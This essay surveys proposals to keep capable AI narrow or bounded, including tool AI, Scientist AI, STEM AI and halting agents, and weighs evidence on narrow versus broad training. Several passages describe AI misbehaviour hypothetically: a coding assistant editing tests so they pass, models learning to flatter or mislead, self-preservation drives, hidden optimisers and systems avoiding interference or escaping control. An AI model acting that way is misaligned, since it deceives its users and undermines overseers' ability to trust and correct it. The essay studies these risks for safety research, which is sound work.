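# Restricting Out-of-Domain Generalization as a Safety Strategy for Capable AI

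## What does it mean to restrict generalization?

Restricting out-of-domain generalization is a proposed way to make AI safer by building systems that are very good at a chosen kind of work, such as predicting protein structures or writing software, and incompetent or inactive at everything else. A milder version allows a system to be broadly capable and tries only to stop what it learns in one kind of training from changing how it acts in unrelated situations. Both versions depart from the design of the leading AI systems of the 2020s, whose developers have aimed for broad ability. The strategy is appealing because people don't worry that a narrow system, such as a chess program, will help someone make a pathogen.

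Suppose a company wants a coding assistant that writes Python and does nothing else. How the company would build one depends on how such a system acquires its abilities.

### Where breadth comes from

Modern AI systems learn from examples rather than from instructions written for each task. The core of a system is a model, a neural network whose outputs depend on numbers called weights, often billions of them. In training, an algorithm repeatedly scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, over an enormous number of steps. The training distribution is the population of inputs from which the examples are drawn, including how often each kind of input occurs. A domain is a bounded class of tasks and inputs, such as Python programming, that people define for some purpose.

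The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general system in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes the most computation. The model learns from text, images or sound gathered from across the internet, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller and usually more specific dataset; the Python company would use worked programming problems. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of worked answers. The model attempts a task, and training makes successful attempts more likely. People can judge the attempts, or, in mathematics and coding, an automatic check can. Developers then join the model to other software, such as a chat window, web access or a filter, to make the system that customers use.

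Most of the breadth comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that this one task requires broad abilities, because the text records the results of many different tasks and a model has to become able to do many of them to predict it well. Predicting the next line of a chemistry lecture, for example, takes some chemistry. If the company fine-tunes a general pretrained model on Python, the resulting Python assistant will still have a good deal of chemistry, law and poetry in its weights.

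### What counts as out of domain

Nobody proposes to eliminate generalization. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) informally defines it as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from those encountered before. A program that plays noughts and crosses by searching every possible game doesn't need this ability, but a Python assistant without it could only return programs from its training data.

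Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalization. Local generalization means handling new cases from a familiar distribution, such as writing a sorting function whose requirements differ slightly from any in the training data. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of related tasks, including ones the designers could not have foreseen, such as working with a code library released after training ended. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has encountered before. The company wants the local kind, probably a good deal of the broad kind, and as little as possible of the extreme kind. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can build that mixture. Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers as well. The latter matter most for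 safety, because nobody has tested for them.

Out-of-domain generalization is what a trained system does on inputs unlike those in its training. The term is easy to apply to a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given an X-ray, but much harder to apply to a model trained on most public text. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this problem and avoids it by using a toy case. The experimenters trained a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of GPT-4-generated stories that should contain no typing errors, and then put typing errors into its inputs. With a commercial model, it would have been hard to be sure that anything so simple was new.

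Broad pretraining makes many domains "less exotic", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, because the training data may already include similar language, concepts or code. But performance can still fall abruptly when the input moves to a different language or to highly specialised jargon, according to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). *From Approximation to Emergence* also counts goals and ways of interacting as part of the distribution. A Python assistant that has only answered single questions is therefore in a new situation when it works unattended on a company's servers, even if all the code there is similar to code it has seen before.

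So "out of domain" has to be defined relative to a particular set of training data. A question about virology is far outside the Python company's fine-tuning data but well inside the pretraining data. If the assistant answers it well, it is using an ability it learned in pretraining that fine-tuning did not remove. Restricting a general model therefore often means suppressing something the model learned directly, rather than stopping a skill from spreading from one domain to another.

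### Breadth of capability

A narrow AI is competent in one domain or a few and needs retraining for others. A general-purpose AI is competent across many domains and can do tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Capability generalization occurs when a system's abilities extend to domains outside its training.

The line between narrow and general is less clear than the definitions suggest. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as narrow. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose, reasoning that such models can be useful for other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. These tasks all fall within one area of molecular biology, so "narrow" seems the better word, but a law that treated general systems differently would have to define which systems count as general.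 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead use a scale that runs from mastery of a single game, through families of related tasks and then several different domains, up to everything human minds do.

Aguirre argues that breadth matters for safety because it makes a system harder to predict. A chess program makes moves that no human could have foreseen, but they are all chess moves. The developers of a general system may not even foresee which domains it will work in, or what sorts of things it will do there.

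The strongest systems of late 2026 are very general. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 per cent on tasks from the ordinary work of the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from graphic design to planning research projects. A few weeks later, Hong (2026) tested the two models' successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that they still fell short of the standard Epoch sets for employees. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR found fast progress in the abilities that bear on AI research.

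### Breadth of behaviour

Behavioural generalization is the spread of tendencies, such as honesty or harmfulness, to domains outside the training that produced them. A system's capabilities can carry over to new situations even when the intended tendencies do not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the trained system still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. The intended goal had not carried over with the skill, because nothing in training distinguished getting the coin from going right.

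It is hard to define a "goal" for software, and Langosco and colleagues do so through prediction. Let τ be the system's path through the test environment. They compare p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if the system is optimising some reward function, with p_dev(τ), its probability if the system is an unoptimised device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), meaning that its path is easier to predict by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it has none. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea from reinforcement learning to any kind of learning, and adds the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

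The Python assistant could go wrong in the same way. If its training rewards programs that pass their tests, it might acquire a tendency to make tests pass by any means. This would look like good programming until the assistant could edit the tests, when it might change them instead of fixing its program.

Langosco and colleagues point out that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal outside its domain can do far more damage than the accidents an incompetent one causes, because it applies all its skill to that goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that measures that normally improve generalization may make this problem worse, since a system that better understands how the world works can plan better toward the wrong goal. This is an argument for limiting a system's capability wherever nobody can vouch for its behaviour.

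But another CoinRun result counts against relying on narrow training for safety. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the trained system pursued it far more reliably. Too little variety in the training levels had produced the wrong goal, and adding a little more largely corrected it. One video game is weak evidence about language models, but the result is a reason not to assume that narrow data give predictable behaviour. Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain can lead to broadly harmful behaviour, is another reason.

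### Agency

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal. A tool AI answers or computes on request and does not pursue goals on its own. The difference is one of degree and has little to do with how much the system knows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality and autonomy (the capacity to act without outside direction) separately, each from 0 to 5. Their four examples are old, but they show clearly that the two can vary independently.

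| System | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 1 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (conversation only) | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools | 3 | 3 |

The self-driving car is narrower than ChatGPT-3.5 but much more autonomous. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything, but it depended on a person to start each task and check the result. These ratings describe a model in a particular setting, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that new tools can change them while the underlying model stays the same. The Python assistant is a tool if it only displays code in a window, but if someone gives the same model a command line and tells it to keep a website running, it becomes an agent without gaining any knowledge.

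### Where the company could intervene

The company can restrict what its assistant learns, have engineers remove some of what it learned later, and limit what the finished system may do.

Restricting what the model learns could mean training from scratch on little besides Python and enough English to follow requests. Data filtering is less drastic and removes material on unwanted subjects from the training data. Both are meant chiefly to prevent misuse of dangerous knowledge, since a model that has learned no virology cannot provide any, however the request is worded. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The company can also constrain fine-tuning so that training on Python does not change how the model acts elsewhere. This is meant to prevent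 unpredicted behaviour in new situations, and it does not remove any of the model's knowledge.

Developing a leading general system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company will more likely start from somebody else's model and try to remove capabilities from it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a given skill or body of knowledge. It too is mainly a defence against misuse, and it is particularly useful when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters.

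Restrictions on how a model is used don't change its abilities. A filter can block requests that aren't about Python, or answers that stray from it, which keeps the system away from situations its developers never tested. The company can also limit the assistant's actions by denying it internet access, running its programs in an isolated environment, or requiring a person to approve each change to a live system. These limits on action are mainly meant to reduce the risk of loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

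Restricting a system to one domain does not make everything it can do there harmless. A system that writes working code can also help write malware, which is itself within the domain of programming. An assistant that knows only programming could do a great deal of harm if it had unrestricted access to a bank's computers, so limits on a system's breadth do not replace limits on its agency.

### Four conditions

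Researchers and campaigners have proposed several versions of the strategy. Whether any of them is viable for highly capable systems depends on four conditions, discussed in turn below.

The strategy works only if engineers can make a model narrow. Either a model must be able to become excellent at Python without the broad pretraining behind today's best coding models, or engineers must be able to start from a broad model and restrict it in a way that lasts. Whether this is possible may differ for abilities and tendencies, so each needs its own evidence.

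Narrowness must also *reduce risk* by making misuse, loss of control or unpredicted behaviour meaningfully less likely, even when people connect many narrow systems.

A restriction makes an assistant less useful, and that loss must be acceptable to whoever bears it. Customers may well prefer a coding assistant that can also read the complaint that reported a bug, or the tax rule that a program is supposed to apply.

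It must also be *enforceable*. If the Python company keeps its assistant narrow while a competitor sells an unrestricted one, or if a customer can restore the missing abilities with cheap fine-tuning, the company's restraint will do little to improve safety.

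## Who proposes keeping AI narrow or bounded, and how?

Some people who want bounded AI would limit what a system knows, while others would let it know almost anything but stop it from acting on its own. Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over the second idea in 2012 under the name "tool AI".

### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, did not recommend donating to the institute. The institute's researchers expected that someone would eventually build a machine vastly more intelligent than people, and that nobody would be able to stop it from pursuing its goal. They wanted to work out in advance how to give it a goal people could live with. Karnofsky thought this plan was extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified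 people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

His alternative was to build software that works like Google Maps, which scores possible routes by such things as distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to take it or ask for another. A tool and an agent, as Karnofsky described them, begin with the same calculation and differ in what follows:

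- Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D.
- A tool then shows the user A, its likely effects, and other actions that score well.
- An agent carries out A.

Karnofsky's tool isn't programmed to increase the quantity P in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people, although it might misread a question and rank the wrong answer first. He restricted only the last step, where the tool reports its results instead of acting on them. The tool could be as broad and intelligent as its builders could make it, and people might even use it to work out how to build a safe agent.

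Karnofsky also anticipated the objection that a tool might need some freedom to act if it needed more data, since gathering data is itself a kind of action. He proposed that the tool report which data would help and how to collect them. Others had told him that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so it made more sense to work on security measures that would stop them.

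Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied the same year that a planning tool might be the best design but would be much harder to make safe than it sounded. A machine that solves difficult problems cannot score every possible action, so its suggestions depend on how it searches as well as on what it is supposed to maximise. Users may also be unable to check the plan they are shown. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm that by reading the sequence. If the designers require plans that people can understand, the machine needs a model of its user and has to choose between explanations according to their effect on that person, which brings back the possibility of manipulation. Yudkowsky also denied that most software makes suggestions. Cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking the driver, and trading programs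 place orders faster than anyone could approve them.

Karnofsky's argument works best where programmers can separate the calculation from the action in the code, as they can with Google Maps. But nobody writes the steps a neural network follows, and there may be no identifiable point where it stops scoring options. Developers can still control whether the output goes to a screen or to a command line. Tool AI is therefore now mainly a restriction on deployment, and the market has moved toward agents instead, as the writer Gwern Branwen predicted. Aguirre noted that by early 2025 major companies were putting vast resources into autonomous systems and calling 2025 the "year of the agent".

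### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre also calls his proposal Tool AI, but he restricts the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the great danger is systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people, because they could replace people entirely. He wants governments to prevent anyone from building such systems, mainly by capping computing power and making developers strictly liable for harm.

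Developers could still build many kinds of systems. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, gives examples that have only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable at a single game. Systems with two properties, such as very intelligent, general systems that only answer questions, are more useful but riskier, and would take major effort to manage. Aguirre accepts that tools can also do harm, but he likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

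Developers could also combine several limited components into a system that is both general and capable, as in Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services. Aguirre would allow this if people could monitor how the parts work together and the whole remained under strict control. For him, strict control means that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous part comes with a guarantee, which is a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, such as a mathematical proof that a person can always shut the program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, but doing the same for a large neural network is still a goal.

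*Keep the Future Human* acknowledges that its proposal would delay some cures. It also acknowledges that AI tools could still help people make chemical weapons, run scams and manipulate one another, and would put many people out of work. Aguirre thinks institutions could probably manage these problems if the tools stayed about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The leading systems are now well past that level, so his assessment doesn't apply to them.

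Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, has made a similar case to larger audiences. In a November 2024 talk in Lisbon, reported in Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024), he called artificial general intelligence "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable" and proposed a way to make tools that people can trust. People would write a specification, and a powerful but untrusted AI would then write the tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. Nobody would need to understand the tool or the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

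A year later, in a talk at Web Summit, Tegmark called such tools "the 95% AI". The name refers to the 95 per cent of Americans who, he says, would rather have AI that solves problems than a superintelligence that could make people obsolete. Web Summit generated the main account of the talk, *The 95% AI* (2025), with AI from an automatic transcript, so its details may not be exact. Tegmark favours AI with one or two of three "superpowers", which are Aguirre's properties under slightly different names. His examples are AlphaFold, which has great ability in its own domain but very little autonomy, and self-driving cars, which have a good deal of both but can only drive.

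The summary also gives a 96 per cent success rate for MIT research in which AI writes programs along with proofs that they are correct. That is useful progress towards Tegmark's tools, but a proof covers only what is specified. It is very hard to specify mathematically that a car must drive considerately, though it is easy to specify that a program must sort a list. The method also needs a powerful, untrusted AI to build the tools, and somebody has to contain that AI while it works.

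Some of the combinations that Aguirre and Tegmark permit are also easier to change than others. If someone connects AlphaFold to a command line, it still only predicts molecular structures. But the same connection would turn a brilliant general question-answerer into an agent, as it did the Python assistant, giving it all three properties. The question-answerer may lack autonomy only because of how people use it, whereas AlphaFold's narrowness is built into the model. A rule that allowed any two properties would have to be much stricter about systems that combine intelligence and generality.

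### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wants to build a system that is intelligent and general, and to use training to keep it from acquiring goals. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where he is scientific director, compares this system, called Scientist AI, to a scientist, who tries to understand the world, rather than an agent, which tries to change it. The proposal restricts the system's agency but leaves its knowledge broad, including knowledge of chemistry, politics and human deception.

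*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) traces the danger in today's models to "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation. Later training rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them, which can teach a model to flatter or mislead. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both of these sources of agency.

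Its core is a Predictor, written Q. Given a statement y and some context x, the Predictor returns a probability, Q(y | x). Training pushes this towards the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior, a set of probabilities fixed before the system has seen any evidence, and D_n is a dataset of n observations. The posterior is what those starting probabilities become once the evidence is taken into account. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it approximates the posterior. An honest Predictor can be wrong because its data are poor, but its answers do not depend on what they would bring about.

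The training data have to separate "X was claimed" from "X is true". Measurements, program outputs and proofs go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. If the Flat Earth Society claims on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset records that the society made the claim. Whether the claim is true is a separate, unobserved variable. For every claim X in the data, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for why somebody made it. Bengio and colleagues expect such explanations to work well, because a single fact about a chemical compound can explain what many people have written about it. A user can then ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say about X. If a character in a novel begs not to be switched off, the Predictor uses the plea as evidence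 about the novel rather than as an example to imitate.

The other main requirement is consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour a Predictor because of what happens after it gives its answers. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as the seemingly harmless practice of keeping whichever version of the model forecasts best after release. A trusted forecaster of share prices could improve its record by moving the market towards its forecasts, and this selection would reward it for doing so. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but those effects do not feed back into its training.

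Bengio and colleagues define this formally through symmetry. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the Predictor with its answers rearranged by σ. The training score J is consequence-invariant if J(σQ) = J(Q), so it cannot favour one of two futures that the prior treats alike. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the published forecast influences the direction. A fully invariant Predictor must pull the marker in opposite directions at opposite positions, such as +5 and −5, and cannot pull at all at 0. It therefore can't draw the marker to +3 from everywhere on the line, but it could still draw it to 0, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. How much protection invariance gives thus depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which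 the paper leaves open.

### The safety argument

Training never reaches the ideal posterior, so Bengio and colleagues include a guardrail in case an imperfect Predictor's errors add up to a disaster. The designers specify a harmful event, H. Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much more likely H would be if it answered than if it said nothing, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor would therefore usually have to underestimate the danger repeatedly to cause serious harm.

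A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe. The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H under the ideal posterior, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

The argument groups Predictors into bands by their training score, so that all the Predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are still random. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the share in any band. At every step t of training,

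probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one Predictor in a million were dangerous at the start, and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability of ending up with one would be at most one in a thousand. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is hard to show that the two numbers are small.

The authors argue that C_bad should be small because a consequence-invariant training process contains no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. For R_shell, they imagine a mental-health support chatbot with a Predictor as its guardrail. To seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

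Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is doubtful because a neural network uses the same internal features for many inputs. One bad rule, such as "a reply in a warm tone is safe", could therefore produce thousands of these errors at once. The CoinRun system from the previous section failed in the same way on level after level because of a single tendency to go right. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training score hardly penalises. Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly. Researchers could refute the argument by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but a failed search would not prove that there are few.

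The argument also requires that nobody chose the prior or the data to steer the results. The ideal posterior must be safe behind the guardrail, and checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this, because many small risks can add up to a large one. Withholding an answer must also be the cautious choice, which it would not be for a system that warns hospital staff when patients are deteriorating.

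Bengio and colleagues say they address only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. They leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, inputs designed to fool the system, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents built around a Predictor. The last omission matters a good deal because LawZero wants to use Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents and block their harmful actions.

### Could anyone build it in time?

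Much of the Scientist AI design is still a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues have no finished method for sorting the world's text into claims and facts, and their accuracy results assume enough data and computation for the Predictor to come close to a posterior that nobody can calculate exactly. Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all the data would be claims, so the Predictor would have to learn what "is true" means largely from measurements and proofs and then apply it correctly to history or politics. Scientist AI therefore depends on out-of-domain generalization rather than restricting it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor answers consistently when a question is paraphrased or translated.

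Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, had already questioned whether prediction can be kept apart from pursuing goals. The question concerned a different plan, in which people would study what a predictive model has learned instead of letting it act. A model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably has to search for good actions internally, so it may contain an optimiser even if it only ever predicts. Bengio and colleagues don't rule this out. They argue that a hidden optimiser would have to show up in the system's explanations or produce a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, which brings the argument back to R_shell. They also accept that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a model to report everything it represents internally.

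Timing is a practical worry because companies are already selling agents, while the 2026 paper presents no trained Predictor. Its design also does not start from an existing language model, so developers would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training on data in a new form. The paper's response to the objection that agents would outcompete a passive system is that separate, inspectable software can do the acting. This is reasonable, but the safety argument does not cover the resulting agent. In the near term, a Predictor looks more plausible as a check on other systems than as a replacement for them.

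### STEM AI

Hubinger also describes STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to make sure that it wasn't considering anything else. Excluding information about people matters most, because a system without a detailed model of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking anyone. Hubinger also suggests that a system that models agents, such as people, is more likely to become an agent itself.

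STEM AI is narrow in a very different way from a model restricted to prevent its use in making biological weapons. That restriction would remove dangerous virology but leave in the novels and office emails that STEM AI would exclude. STEM AI addresses deception and loss of control, but it might well keep the virology, and it could still be very good at helping a person poison others.

Hubinger doesn't think restricting the subject matter would be enough. A system that is extremely good at solving scientific problems might still benefit from acquiring resources or avoiding interference, which would put it in conflict with people. It could also design another system that wasn't confined to science. He would therefore also check the model's internals to confirm either that it contains no optimiser or that any optimiser in it is directed only at the immediate task.

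STEM AI might help cure major diseases through progress on problems like protein folding, and Hubinger thinks its economic gains could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. But it could not help researchers align later systems with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about people. It might also speed up the technology behind more dangerous AI without making that AI any safer.

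Another proposal that Hubinger reviews restricts out-of-domain behaviour directly. People judge an agent's work in one domain, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the agent to score well with that model. They also train the agent to halt whenever it meets a situation too unlike its training. This would prevent many accidents if the agent could reliably recognise such situations. That is difficult when the difference is small, as in CoinRun, where moving the coin changed only a small part of the picture.

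### What each proposal limits

| Proposal | Breadth of knowledge | Behaviour | Autonomy | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI (2012) | No limit | Reports options to a user | Carries out no plans | A person decides what to do |
| Tool AI (2025) | Limited in systems that are highly intelligent and autonomous | Guarantees for autonomous parts | Limited in systems that are highly intelligent and general | People make key decisions; limits on public release |
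| 95% AI | As in the 2025 Tool AI | Proof that a tool meets its specification | As in the 2025 Tool AI | Legal safety standards |
| Scientist AI | No limit | No training reward for consequences | None in the Predictor | A guardrail withholds risky answers |
| STEM AI | Science, engineering and mathematics, without people | Internal checks for optimisers | No direct limit | Scientific and technical problems |
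| Halting agent | One domain | Stops in unfamiliar situations | Acts only within its domain | One domain |

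## Can strong narrow skills be learned without broad training?

STEM AI and the narrow tools that Aguirre and Tegmark favour are feasible only if developers can make a system excellent at one kind of work without first teaching it most other kinds. Some evidence that this may be hard comes from Tegmark's own research group. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best models for mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Specialised models, too, are usually built from general ones. For example, the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes formal mathematical proofs, made it by further training a general model.

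Convenience could explain this, since a company with a good general model has little reason to start from scratch. Michaud and colleagues trained very small networks on an artificial task to find out whether breadth can also be necessary.

### Learning parity

Michaud and colleagues call their task compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a group of bits (0s and 1s) is whether it contains an even or an odd number of 1s. Each input is a string of task bits, which hold the data, and control bits, which show which subtasks are switched on. Each subtask uses a fixed set of positions among the task bits, and no two subtasks share a position. The correct answer is the parity of the bits at the positions of all the switched-on subtasks, taken together. The task is composite when more than one subtask is on.

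Suppose there are two subtasks and four task bits. Subtask A uses the first and third task bits, and subtask B uses the second and fourth. If the task bits are 1011, these are the answers:

| Control bits | Subtasks switched on | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1, 1 | Even |
| 01 | B | 0, 1 | Odd |
| 11 | A and B | 1, 0, 1, 1 | Odd |

The network sees only the strings and the answers, so it has to discover which positions matter.

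The main experiment used four subtasks of four bits each, among 64 task bits. The composite task switched on all four subtasks, so it required the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random start, on equal amounts of the four simple subtasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, typically within 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

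Parity is hard to learn because a nearly correct method can score no better than guessing. A network that uses only 15 of the 16 bits is right half the time, since the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. The training score therefore barely indicates which way to adjust the weights, and there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64. The simple subtasks are much easier because there are only 635,376 ways to choose four positions. Once a network can compute the four small parities, the composite task is just the parity of those four results. In the example above, A is even and B is odd, so together they are odd.

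Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks computed the small parities in one layer and combined them in the next. Consistent with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) learned the composite task, and those 19 took much longer.

The experiment shows that learning a narrow skill can depend on learning other skills first, but its "broad" training added only the four components of the composite task. This supports training a system on a skill's prerequisites, not on everything. If engineers knew the prerequisites of good programming, they could perhaps teach those and leave out chemistry and poetry. But nobody has such a list, and it may be long. To write a program that calculates sales tax, for example, the Python assistant needs arithmetic, English and a basic understanding of what a shop is.

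Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They also give self-driving cars as a counterexample, since these don't need to learn from a broad body of text. The result also concerns only how efficiently a network learns, because a network might learn 16-bit parity by training on that task alone if it had vastly more examples. But developers have limited data and money.

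### Where narrow training works

Several systems have reached the top of their fields by learning from one kind of data, without training on text from across the internet. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules, and it beat a leading program at each. AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures from databases of protein sequences and roughly 170,000 known structures. GraphCast, another DeepMind system, learned from about four decades of weather records. Its ten-day forecasts were more accurate than those of the leading conventional system on about 90 per cent of the measures its developers checked.

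Their domains have several features in common. Data are plentiful, or the system can produce more by playing. There is a clear score, such as winning the game or the distance between a predicted atom and the real one. The input also contains nearly everything relevant to the answer, so the system needs no language and little common sense. People had often already done much to narrow the problem. Biologists spent decades collecting protein structures in a standard format, and meteorologists turned scattered measurements into a consistent record of the whole atmosphere.

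Programming has only some of these features. A contest problem comes close to having them all, because its statement is complete and automatic tests score the answer. But if a customer complains that an online shop "does something odd with refunds", the programmer has to know what a refund is and guess what the customer expected. The Python company would probably find it easier to build a narrow contest-solver than a narrow replacement for one of its engineers.

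### Specialists against generalists

In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, on roughly equal parts financial documents and general text. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, soon did better on most of the financial tests that researchers gave to both. This shows that a general model can quickly overtake an expensive specialised one, but it is weak evidence about the effect of specialisation itself, because OpenAI almost certainly used far more computing power.

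OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. OpenAI began with o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems. Engineers also designed a contest procedure in which the new system, o1-ioi, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose up to 50 to submit. On the contest site CodeForces, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and adding the contest procedure raised it to 2214.

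Then an early version of o3, OpenAI's next general model, reached 2724 without the hand-designed procedure. On the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 about 396; a gold medal required about 360. During training, o3 had learned some useful methods by itself, such as writing a slow, simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

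Specialisation had still made o1 much better at contests. The result doesn't show that specialisation had stopped helping, because o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1 and OpenAI did not report a contest specialist built from o3. Two later projects reached gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used more computation to generate and choose between solutions from the general model gpt-oss-120b. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes further training on contest problems, followed by repeated refinement of each solution. That specialist, like o1-ioi, started from a pretrained model.

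Most of the 2026 comparisons are in medicine. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. General models from the leading companies scored highest, but medical fine-tuning improved models on nearly everything over their general versions. Some medical models also beat much larger general models. *From Small to Large* (2026) gives a similar result for MedGemma, Google's family of medical models. The version with 27 billion weights answered 84.7 per cent of 3,076 medical questions correctly, ahead of two larger general models.

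Small specialized models do best on tightly defined tasks. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a classifier with 100 million weights that sorted patients' requests better than two far larger language models. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because only the classifier had trained on the hospital's own data. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma also outperformed much larger general models at interpreting medical images.

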